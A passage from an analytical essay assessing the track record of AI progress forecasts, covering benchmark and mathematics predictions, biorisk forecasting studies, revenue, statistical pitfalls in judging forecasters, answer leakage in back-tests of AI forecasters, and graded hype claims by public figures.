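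A reader commented below the article that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to two. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had each solved one problem and together had solved three, so the field as a whole had advanced less than the jump from one to five suggests. But the question is about the best score, so the forecast for 2026 was still too low. Todd gives an even higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems.

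The panel's forecast of AI's 80% time horizon helps explain what went wrong. While the survey was still open in April and May, a model passed the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 (3 hours) and almost reached the experts' (3.4 hours). To grow from the starting value of 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months, the time horizon would have to double about every seven months, which matches the trend since 2019 rather than the faster one since 2024. A four-month doubling time would have given about 6.4 hours. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast 6 hours.

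The experts seem to have expected a slowdown after that. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their median date for an 80% time horizon of 8 hours was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Even with a seven-month doubling time, a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach 8 hours by September 2027.

AI also progressed quickly at forecasting itself. Good Judgment notes that in February 2026 the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028. By July several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They had not yet beaten them, so 2028 could still turn out to be right.

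### Mathematics

The largest errors were in forecasts about open problems in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd. AI seems to have solved one less than two years after the estimates, with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

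The researchers' median of 2054 still left some chance of an early solution. If the chance is the same every year, a median wait of 30 years implies a chance of about 4.5% in the first two. Todd's shorter-term and more explicit forecast, made in 2025, was hardly better, at 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

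LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. The doubters' written reasons show where they went wrong. They pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Many thought the other six needed new concepts, which language models could not produce. A mathematician on the panel wrote that AI could get new results with known techniques, but only ones that would be very easy for leading mathematicians. The optimists emphasised that mathematics has a clear structure and computers can check proofs, especially in languages such as Lean.

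Some doubters gave low forecasts for 2027 and 2030 for a different reason. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits two years before awarding a prize, so they thought those dates almost impossible whatever AI could do. If LEAP's organisers wait for the prize before resolving the question, these panellists may score well for a reason unrelated to AI's ability.

### Biology in a test and in a laboratory

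Two studies of biological risk produced errors in opposite directions. The first, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 was already that good in April 2025, months after the survey.

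This error affected the study's main result. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI reached that level on the test. Anyone who held both views and learned about o3 would have to raise their risk estimate fivefold or decide the test mattered less than they had thought.

The second study concerned practical work. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. At random, it let some of them use only the internet and others the internet plus AI models from mid-2025. Before the results were in, 77 people forecast how many novices in each group would complete all three main tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the medians:

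| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts implied that AI would more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The numbers were small, with about five people succeeding without AI and four with it. Even so, the true success rate with AI is unlikely to be above 13%, so the median forecast was too high. Part of the error was unrelated to AI, because the forecasters also overestimated how many novices would succeed with only the internet.

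Participants in the first study underestimated how well AI would answer questions about laboratory work, while those in the second overestimated how much it would help beginners do it. This is only one comparison, between different groups, and the trial used older models than those available in 2026. It also complicates the AI Digest result, because OpenAI based its "high" biological risk rating on its own judgement of what its models might do, not on a trial like this one.

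### Todd's comparison of groups

In October 2026 Todd compared the forecasts of several groups over the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that what they expected in 6 months took 6 to 18 months.

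His evidence includes several of the forecasts above and some others. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have an annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

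The timing of the comparison favours his conclusion. A forecast for December 2026 can prove too low in October, if the result has already passed it, but it usually can't prove too high until the deadline. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts for 2030, and five will turn out too low and five too high. By 2026 the results may have passed three of the low forecasts, but none of the high ones can have failed yet. Anyone who counts then will find three underestimates and no overestimates, although the full record will be balanced.

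Several LEAP forecasts that might be too high have not yet resolved. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024, while superforecasters expected 2%. Todd forecast $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 and thinks this may be too optimistic. The same bias affects the XPT's Olympiad question. Participants forecast the year of the first gold medal, so the question could resolve by 2025 only if AI had succeeded. The AI Digest survey is free of this bias because all its questions had the same deadline, and its record was more mixed.

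The choice of period also matters. Progress was unusually fast during the 18 months, so many of the forecasts missed for the same reason. They are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting tendency than the same number of independent misses would be. Prieto's earlier period showed no overall lean.

The evidence for the general direction of error is stronger than the evidence for how the groups rank. Superforecasters gave much lower forecasts than the experts in the XPT, but they gave slightly higher forecasts for time horizons in 2026 and were more optimistic than the other groups about AI forecasting. The assessment of company leaders depends on which of their remarks Todd chose, since most didn't include a probability or exact terms.

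"Almost everyone" also leaves out some people who expected too much progress. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025, it estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depends on the method: a simple average over the 15 predictions gives 75%, and seven of the 15 concern computing power. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. But the scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. Todd puts the scenario's later record at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace and counts it among the most accurate forecasts. That may be fair, but *AI 2027* still predicted more progress than happened.

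Todd was also grading his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and a finding that critics were too sceptical supports his case. But he also reports his failures. Two of the five formal forecasts he scored fell outside his ranges, both because he expected too little. His central estimate for FrontierMath scores at the end of 2026 was 32%, lower than the median AI Digest respondent had forecast for the end of 2025. His conclusion about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue doesn't depend on trusting him, because he made his formal forecasts on LEAP's panel, so the institute has a record of them, and anyone can look up the benchmark scores.

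### Different kinds of question

| Kind of question | Usual error | Main evidence | Exceptions or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Too low | XPT, Cybench, OSWorld, LEAP | SWE-bench Verified, and Metaculus on FrontierMath in 2025 |
| Open mathematical problems | Far too low | AI researchers' median of 2054 | Closely related events |
| Revenue | Too low | AI Digest, LEAP's superforecasters, *AI 2027* | Todd's forecast for 2026 may be too high |
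| Hardware and paper counts | Too high | Metaculus tournament | Weak measures of AI progress |
| Practical laboratory skill | Too high | Active Site trial | One trial, with models from 2025 |
| Jobs and GDP | Small so far | Most forecasters expected little change | Most forecasts fall due in 2027 or later |
| Public attitudes | Too high | AI Digest | One question |

The good record on jobs and GDP took little skill, because a forecast of "no change" would have done about as well. The harder forecasts have not resolved yet. LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of more than 4%.

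### Rival explanations

Todd attributes his errors mainly to choosing a forecast midway between the slow and fast trends, and to underestimating how quickly a benchmark score can rise once it leaves the bottom of the scale. The LEAP experts' time-horizon forecast fits this explanation well because it matches the older, slower trend. The revenue forecasts fit too, because many AI Digest respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year when it grew almost fivefold. But this doesn't explain the forecasts that were too high.

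A second possibility is that AI's abilities improve faster than people can put them to use. This would explain both the benchmark scores and the results on laboratory skills, jobs and public concern. The main evidence against it is revenue, which came much sooner than forecasters expected. Perhaps a fairly small number of heavy users can produce a lot of revenue without much effect on the rest of the economy, but none of these exercises tested that.

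Epoch AI suggests that people forecast benchmarks better than social effects partly because they have more good data on benchmarks. That could explain why some errors were larger than others, but not why forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

The choice of benchmarks may also help explain why forecasts were too low. Question writers prefer tests on which models still score badly, because a nearly saturated test is less interesting to forecast. These scores have a lot of room to rise, and well-funded laboratories work on raising them for that reason. Forecasters could have allowed for this, however, and on SWE-bench Verified they overcorrected, predicting higher scores than models achieved.

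The misses since 2022 might also share a single cause, forecasters' failure to foresee how much progress would speed up. If so, their forecasts should stop being too low as they adjust. Todd thinks he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025, and the FrontierMath forecasts made after o3 came out were too high. But the LEAP panel's forecasts in December 2025 and May 2026 were still too low, even though the institute had reported in September 2025 that forecasters were underestimating AI, which is evidence against a quick adjustment.

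Doubling every expected change to correct for this lean would have made the median forecast less accurate on five of the seven numerical questions in the AI Digest survey and more accurate on only two, Cybench and revenue. For SWE-bench Verified, starting from o3's score, the corrected forecast would have been 104%, an impossible score.

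## What a track record can and cannot show

A good track record is a reason to trust a forecaster's next prediction only if it reflects skill rather than luck, and if that skill carries over to the new question. If the XPT's experts beat its superforecasters on AI, for example, that would justify giving more weight to their views about 2040 only if both conditions held. Most AI track records are too short to distinguish skill from luck, and there is little evidence on whether skill carries over.

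### Four questions, little more than one

Better language models drove all four of the XPT's settled AI results, so the results were not independent. If they had been, they would favour the experts' outlook over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If we treat them as a single question with a typical gap between the two groups, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1 (the fourth root of 65). A reader with other reasons to trust the superforecasters could reasonably still trust them at 3 to 1, but that would be hard to justify at 65 to 1.

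A rough formula gives the number of independent questions that n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

ρ is the correlation between the results of any two questions. With four questions, the answer is 1.2 if the correlation is 0.8 and 1.6 if it is 0.5. The correlation has to be a guess, because four questions are far too few to estimate it.

Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, written in 2024 during a contest for forecasting bots, proposes giving correlated questions less weight. One example is a set of questions on whether each of 15 countries would confirm cases of a type of mpox. Either the disease spreads and many resolve Yes, or it doesn't and most resolve No, so the set should count as more than one question but much less than 15. Each of N logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed 1, 2 or 3, gets a weight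 of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so six such questions together count as 2.4.

These weights changed the bots' ranking a good deal. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, partly because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as one and a half. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than a hundred questions. If a defensible change to the scoring can move a bot 18 places, its original rank was weak evidence of its skill.

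A third bot ranked 40th among the bots but first when Metaculus compared each bot directly with professional forecasters. It had given a 1% chance to a pop song that went on to win an award, which severely lowered its score. The direct comparison excluded that question because the professionals hadn't answered it. On the questions both had answered, the bot led by about 7 points per question, with a 95% range from 14 points behind to 28 ahead. To show that a 7-point lead was real, Metaculus would have needed about nine times as many questions. Few people have answered that many questions about AI, let alone that many independent ones.

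### One perfect record in a thousand

If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten questions that are no more predictable than coin flips, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. On average, about one person will do so, and about ten more will get nine right. Someone who sees the perfect record without knowing about the other 999 people is likely to mistake that person's luck for skill.

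Suppose that ten of the 1,000 are skilled and get 80% of such questions right, while the other 990 guess. On average, the skilled group will produce 1.07 perfect records and the guessers 0.97. A perfect record therefore raises the chance that someone is skilled from 1% to about 53%, but guessing remains almost as likely. The next ten questions are much more informative because the person wasn't selected for their answers to them. If someone with a perfect record gets at least eight of those right, the chance that they are skilled rises to about 93%.

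Metaculus used the same idea to choose its team of bots. It picked the bots that did best on questions the professionals had not answered, then compared the team with the professionals on the other questions.

Correlated questions make it more likely that a forecaster will win by luck, because one bet on their common cause can affect every answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of questions about American politics that all depend on an election with even odds. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who assumes that one side will win and answers 95% or 5% throughout gets 0.0025 if that side wins and 0.90 if it loses. The second strategy has a much worse average score, 0.45, but in a large contest the top scorer will probably be someone who used it and guessed right. The same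 can happen in AI forecasting if many questions depend on whether progress speeds up.

Reputations in this field also come from selection after the fact. In 2021, four years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that anticipated chatbots, AI agents and models that write out their reasoning. People still read it because so much of it came true. How much credit it deserves depends partly on how many people wrote similar essays in 2021 that are now forgotten. Correct predictions that were specific and unusual still deserve more credit than correct guesses about a coin flip, because few people would make them by chance.

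### Right about the risk, behind on points

A good forecaster can also have a bad record for decades. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere imagines a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, that has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until the catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average, someone who correctly says 2% every year will score worse than someone who says 0%.

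The table shows total scores if the event happens in the fiftieth year. Lower is better for the Brier score, and closer to zero is better for the log score.

| Yearly forecast | Brier, 49 quiet years | Brier, all 50 years | Log, 49 quiet years | Log, all 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −∞ |
| 0.1% | 0.00005 | 0.998 | −0.05 | −6.96 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.99 | −4.90 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 1.30 | −5.16 | −7.47 |

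Under the Brier score, the person who was right all along beats the one who said 0% by a total of 0.02 points. One ordinary question can shift a total by ten times as much, so the difference would never show in a record that also included ordinary questions. The log score separates the two clearly, but only in the last year. Under that score, constant alarm is no safer than complacency, since the person who said 10% finishes behind the one who said 0.1%.

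Waiting longer doesn't reliably show whether a forecast of an unlikely event was right. An event with a 2% chance of happening each year has an 82% chance of not happening within ten years, and a 36% chance of not happening within 50. A decade without an AI disaster is therefore weak evidence against someone who gave AI a small yearly chance of causing one, and somewhat stronger evidence against someone who gave it a large chance.

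Some records are biased the other way. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions on whether something will happen within ten years, each with a 20% chance. About two resolve Yes in the first year, and none can resolve No until the tenth. On the questions that have resolved, a perfect forecaster who said 20% has a Brier score of 0.64, while an over-optimistic one who said 50% has 0.25. The optimist stays ahead for nine years. Once the remaining questions resolve No, the perfect forecaster averages 0.16 and the optimist 0.25. A league table of AI forecasters made partway through such a period will favour people who expected a lot to happen, whether or not they had good reasons.

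### From next year to 2100

Even a record that shows skill may concern the wrong kind of question. People mostly earn good records on questions that resolve within a year or two, while the AI forecasts that matter most concern decades. Sempere suspects that some habits that help with short-term questions hurt long-term forecasts. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice about next month but may be bad advice about 2050. Forecasters can't easily find out whether a habit hurts, because long-range questions give them few chances to learn from mistakes.

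There is little direct evidence on long-range forecasting. Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, found in earlier work that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Sempere contrasts this with a 2023 study in which experts' 25-year forecasts of slow-moving political variables had a Brier score of 0.07, close to the perfect score of 0. Without a baseline, that score doesn't show how much the experts knew, because someone who said 7.5% every time would get the same score if 7.5% of the events happened.

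The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared XPT participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. The more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so nobody could use their record to settle the argument about these risks.

Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run questions despite this result. The institute could compare short-run accuracy only with opinions on the long-run questions, which have no answers yet. Luck in the short-run scores would also weaken the measured correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in those scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1, which would be hard to distinguish from zero with 169 participants.

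The scores did reflect large differences in ability. A sample of educated members of the public did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median XPT participant, about the gap between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. So a short-run record may be good enough to identify people who forecast badly, but not to choose between two groups who both forecast fairly well. Samotsvety, Sempere's own forecasting group, and the XPT's superforecasters were both selected for their past accuracy, yet Samotsvety expected AI to be more transformative. The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, which will at least let researchers compare accuracy over three years with accuracy over eight.

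Epoch AI divided respondents to the AI Digest survey into those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group had an average score of −0.014 and the second 0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so this difference is tiny and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

Epoch AI's explanation is that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away, while Lifland expected it around 2031. Much of their disagreement is about whether benchmarks are a good guide to real work, and a year of accurate benchmark forecasts from either of them would not help settle that.

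### From technology to politics

Cleo Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) argues that some people's good records in forecasting AI will soon be less useful. "Alpha" is finance slang for an edge over the market. In Nardo's view, these people had an edge because they took trends in computing power and capability seriously, even when the resulting forecasts sounded like science fiction. But politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and no trend line shows whether the United States and China will negotiate or how voters will react to job losses.

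Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is Nardo's main evidence. Its technical predictions mostly came true, including the size of the largest training run in 2024. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological systems, and AI that changed people's political views. Kokotajlo has said he was basically wrong about propaganda and probably wrong about persuasion. In the later scenario *AI 2027*, China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026. Several Chinese companies still compete, and Lifland and colleagues count that part of the scenario as a miss.

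Nardo adds that *AI 2027* was less precise than the 2021 essay, although a team spent months on it and looked only two years ahead instead of five. This is weaker evidence, because the team may have become better at stating its uncertainty.

The two works also share an author, so they are closer to one record than two. The line between technical and political predictions is a matter of judgment. Nardo lists AI revenue among the mostly technical successes, but revenue is an economic outcome. The AI Digest respondents were much worse at forecasting revenue than benchmark scores, which supports Nardo's point only if revenue counts as economic.

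FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) rates the scenario's political predictions more favourably. In the scenario, the Defense Department contracts directly with the leading AI company, the government threatens to use emergency production powers, and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. After Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon threatened to use those powers and designated the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026. The similarities are striking, but in the scenario individuals lose influence inside a company, whereas the government actually blacklisted a whole company. FutureSearch, which contributed to the original timeline forecast, admits that it can't measure how closely a story matches events.

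A longer record gives Nardo mixed support. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the following year and grades the previous ones. It gave itself these scores for 2018 to 2024, with half credit for partial successes:

| Topic | Predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
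| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

Predictions about geopolitics and investment did badly, as Nardo would expect, but policy did slightly better than research, and hardware did worse than both. There are too few predictions to settle whether Nardo is right. If one of the four geopolitical predictions had been a success instead of a miss, the geopolitics score would have been 63%, the same as for research.

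The AI Futures Project has conceded Nardo's point in one respect. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that their forecasts are now conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. This makes the forecasts clearer, but if governments do slow AI down, the condition will fail and the track record won't show whether the dates were right.

### One scenario, many grades

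The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* several times, with different results. A figure of 100% means events moved as fast as in the scenario.

| When and how | Pace compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| February 2026, averages of category scores | 58% to 66%, reported as about 65% |
| February 2026, mean of 15 predictions | 75% |
| February 2026, median of 15 predictions | 84% |
| July 2026, preliminary update | About 75% |
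| August 2026, revised set of predictions | 70% to 90% |
| Time horizons alone, against a central model trajectory | 104% |
| Time horizons alone, against the curve on the website | 66% |

The first three rows use the same predictions and the same events. To see how they can differ, suppose that seven predictions about computing power are exactly on pace and eight others, two in each of four categories, are at 55% of that pace. The mean of the 15 predictions is 76%. The mean of the five categories is 64%, because computing power now counts for a fifth instead of almost half. AI Futures Project prefers the second method because it considers computing power a less central sign of progress than capability. That reason is sensible, and the method also produced a less flattering headline figure. The choice still matters, because something that the scenario places two years after its start would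 take 37 months at 65% of the pace but 29 months at 84%.

The last two rows differ because of the graph error described earlier. AI Futures Project adds that its newer model would have produced a figure between the two.

For the August grading, Lifland and colleagues dropped predictions whose dates had passed. These included the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slow, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace. Their biggest error was on public interest in AI, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than the survey showed. They may be right, but graders are more likely to doubt a measure when it makes their own predictions look wrong.

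Readers can also misunderstand a single item. In the February grading, AI's speed-up of AI research was at only 17% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts took this to mean that the speed-up itself was 17% of what the scenario predicted, and corrected its article after Kokotajlo and Lifland objected. They explained that the number was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up.

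In an invented example, a scenario has AI making research 1.2 times as fast at the start and 1.5 times as fast a year later. Its authors later decide that the real figures were 1.05 and 1.25. The speedup rose by 0.05, or 17% of the predicted 0.30, if measured from the original starting point, but by 0.20, or 67%, if measured from the corrected one.

Nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so its grade can change quickly. In August it was still well behind the scenario's other measures. In November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. AI improved between the two gradings, but new evidence about one company probably explains much of the change.

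### Half marks and loud claims

The *State of AI Report* had graded 69 predictions by its 2026 edition, with 33 successes, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full successes count, 57% if partial ones get half credit, and 67% if they get full credit. For the ten predictions made in 2025, the same three methods give 20%, 45% and 70%.

The *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial successes. It gives a reason for every verdict, so others can disagree. It predicted that opposition to data centres would sway certain American elections in 2026, and graded this a partial success because critics of data centres had won primaries, even though the effect on the November elections was still unknown. It also predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard. It counted this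 as a success after a model called Kimi K3 came first on a leaderboard for web development, and noted that the model did not lead overall. That fits the wording of the prediction, but a stricter grader might have wanted a broader ranking.

Even an agreed success rate would be hard to interpret, because the predictions have no probabilities attached. A 48% success rate would be excellent if each prediction had a 25% chance of coming true, but poor if each had a 70% chance. The report argues that most of its predictions were long shots. This is plausible for some, but nobody recorded the odds beforehand.

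Outside graders don't mark their own predictions, but they still choose which predictions to mark. AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls the "loudest public predictions" about AI. By September 2026, five of its 11 entries had settled, and one of those had come true. With so few cases, the true success rate for such claims could be anywhere from below 1% to about 72%. More importantly, the loudest claims tend to be the most extreme. Suppose 100 people predict when something will happen and their median is exactly right. If a website records only the five earliest dates, all five will be wrong. Claims with early deadlines also settle first. Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI was about a decade away is still open on the site, while several claims about 2025 have already failed.

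Two AI models check the ledger's verdicts, but this can't correct for how the claims and evidence were chosen. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows that AI didn't replace radiologists, but not whether it could read scans better than they could.

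### AI forecasters that may have seen the answers

AI systems now make forecasts too. Waiting for events to test those forecasts takes months, so developers often use a *back-test*, in which they ask a model about events that have already happened and try to restrict it to information from before those events. If any later information gets through, the model may be remembering the answer or looking it up rather than predicting it, a problem that people's track records mostly don't have.

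Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because the traveller couldn't know that it was no until 2040. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, had settled early in this way. Questions written afterwards from news articles have a related flaw, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in such a dataset was whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

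Search engines also leak information. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to those dated between January and September 2024. One result was dated January but mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize the group won in October. Another search, for "jan 6" and limited to pages from before 2020, returned pages about American politics, although that date became politically important only in 2021. Most of these pages may have been old, but the search engine ranked them using later information.

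A model's stated training cutoff does not guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi in November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They accept that this could have been a guess, because in October the press had already discussed a possible visit.

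A small leak of answers can reverse a comparison between a model and human forecasters. Suppose people have an average Brier score of 0.19 on 100 questions and a model would score 0.20 without leaked answers. If the model has the answers to ten typical questions, its score falls to 0.18 and it appears to forecast better than people. A model can also do well by copying human forecasts. People on Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model with access to their forecasts could match them just by repeating them.

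ForecastBench and Metaculus's contests use questions about events that haven't happened yet, which prevents most leaks but not copying. But live records build up slowly. By the time a model has a year of settled forecasts, its developer has usually released a successor, which has no live record.

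## How hype enters forecasts and their grading

Hype is a claim that is stronger than the evidence for it. A critic who calls something impossible may have as little evidence as a company leader who calls it imminent, so both can be guilty of hype. Whether a claim was hype depends on the evidence available at the time, so a hyped claim can still come true.

Hyped claims distort forecasts when people mistake them for information about AI, or when people overreact to a false claim and stop listening to true ones. They distort grading because most of them are vague enough that people can argue about what the speaker meant.

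### Six claims and their exact words

AI Forecast Ledger has graded four of the claims in the table. Some of the wording comes from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of public forecasts. Musk's wording comes from Gary Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026). Marcus also made the last claim in the table, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025).

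| Speaker and date | Words | Source | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | AI Forecast Ledger | 2021 | Advice to stop training radiologists was wrong; ability not tested |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | Marcus | End of 2025 | Missed |
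| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | Altman's blog | End of 2025 | Too vague to fail |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Taylor | September 2025 | Missed for code in general |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based" | Taylor | July 2026 | About right |
| Gary Marcus, July 2025 | Schmidt's prediction is "pure fantasy" | Marcus | July 2026 | Wrong |

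Altman said that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, a forecast that is almost impossible to prove wrong. AI Forecast Ledger shortens it to "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", which is a stronger claim than he made, and counts it as a miss. He also said agents might "materially change the output of companies", without saying how large a change would be material.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, named a percentage and a deadline but didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. Taylor marks the claim false "in the relevant sense" and rejects lines of code as a measure. A company whose engineers use AI for nearly everything could pass 90% while most of the world's programmers are far below it.

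Musk's claim is easier to grade because "any one human" sets a high bar. He has since made similar claims with later dates. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". On August 31, 2026, he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus calls this the old prediction with a new date. That is slightly unfair, since the new version leaves out physical work, but Musk did quietly replace a forecast he had called certain. The first deadline was 20 months away when he set it and the latest was 16, so the predicted wait has shrunk by only four months in over two years.

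Marcus and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa offered to bet Musk $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars on each of the 2024 and 2026 claims, and that Musk didn't respond.

Schmidt's claim is harder to grade. He didn't define "world-class mathematician", and a few months after he spoke, a false announcement damaged the credibility of AI mathematics.

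### Ten solutions that already existed

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing erdosproblems.com, a list of more than a thousand problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. One seemed too easy to still be open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he asked ChatGPT about it and got a pointer to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others.

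According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". This was true, but Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then falsely wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that he lists a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves it. Demis Hassabis, who leads the rival Google DeepMind, replied "This is embarrassing." *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

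Someone writing a forecasting question could easily have made Weil's mistake by counting how many problems on the website changed from "open" to "solved". Between October and early 2026, AI tools helped to move about 100 problems to "solved", but mostly by searching the literature. The count would have risen sharply before AI's mathematical ability had improved much.

Some observers then became too pessimistic. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The episode was good evidence that OpenAI's staff had not checked their claim, but very weak evidence about whether a model could soon prove something new, because nobody had shown a model trying and failing.

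A forecaster might have given AI a 20% chance of producing a historically important proof within a year, then cut this to 5% out of embarrassment for OpenAI. Such a proof arrived seven months later, so the cut would have lowered their log score from −1.61 to −3.00.

### What AI proved in 2026

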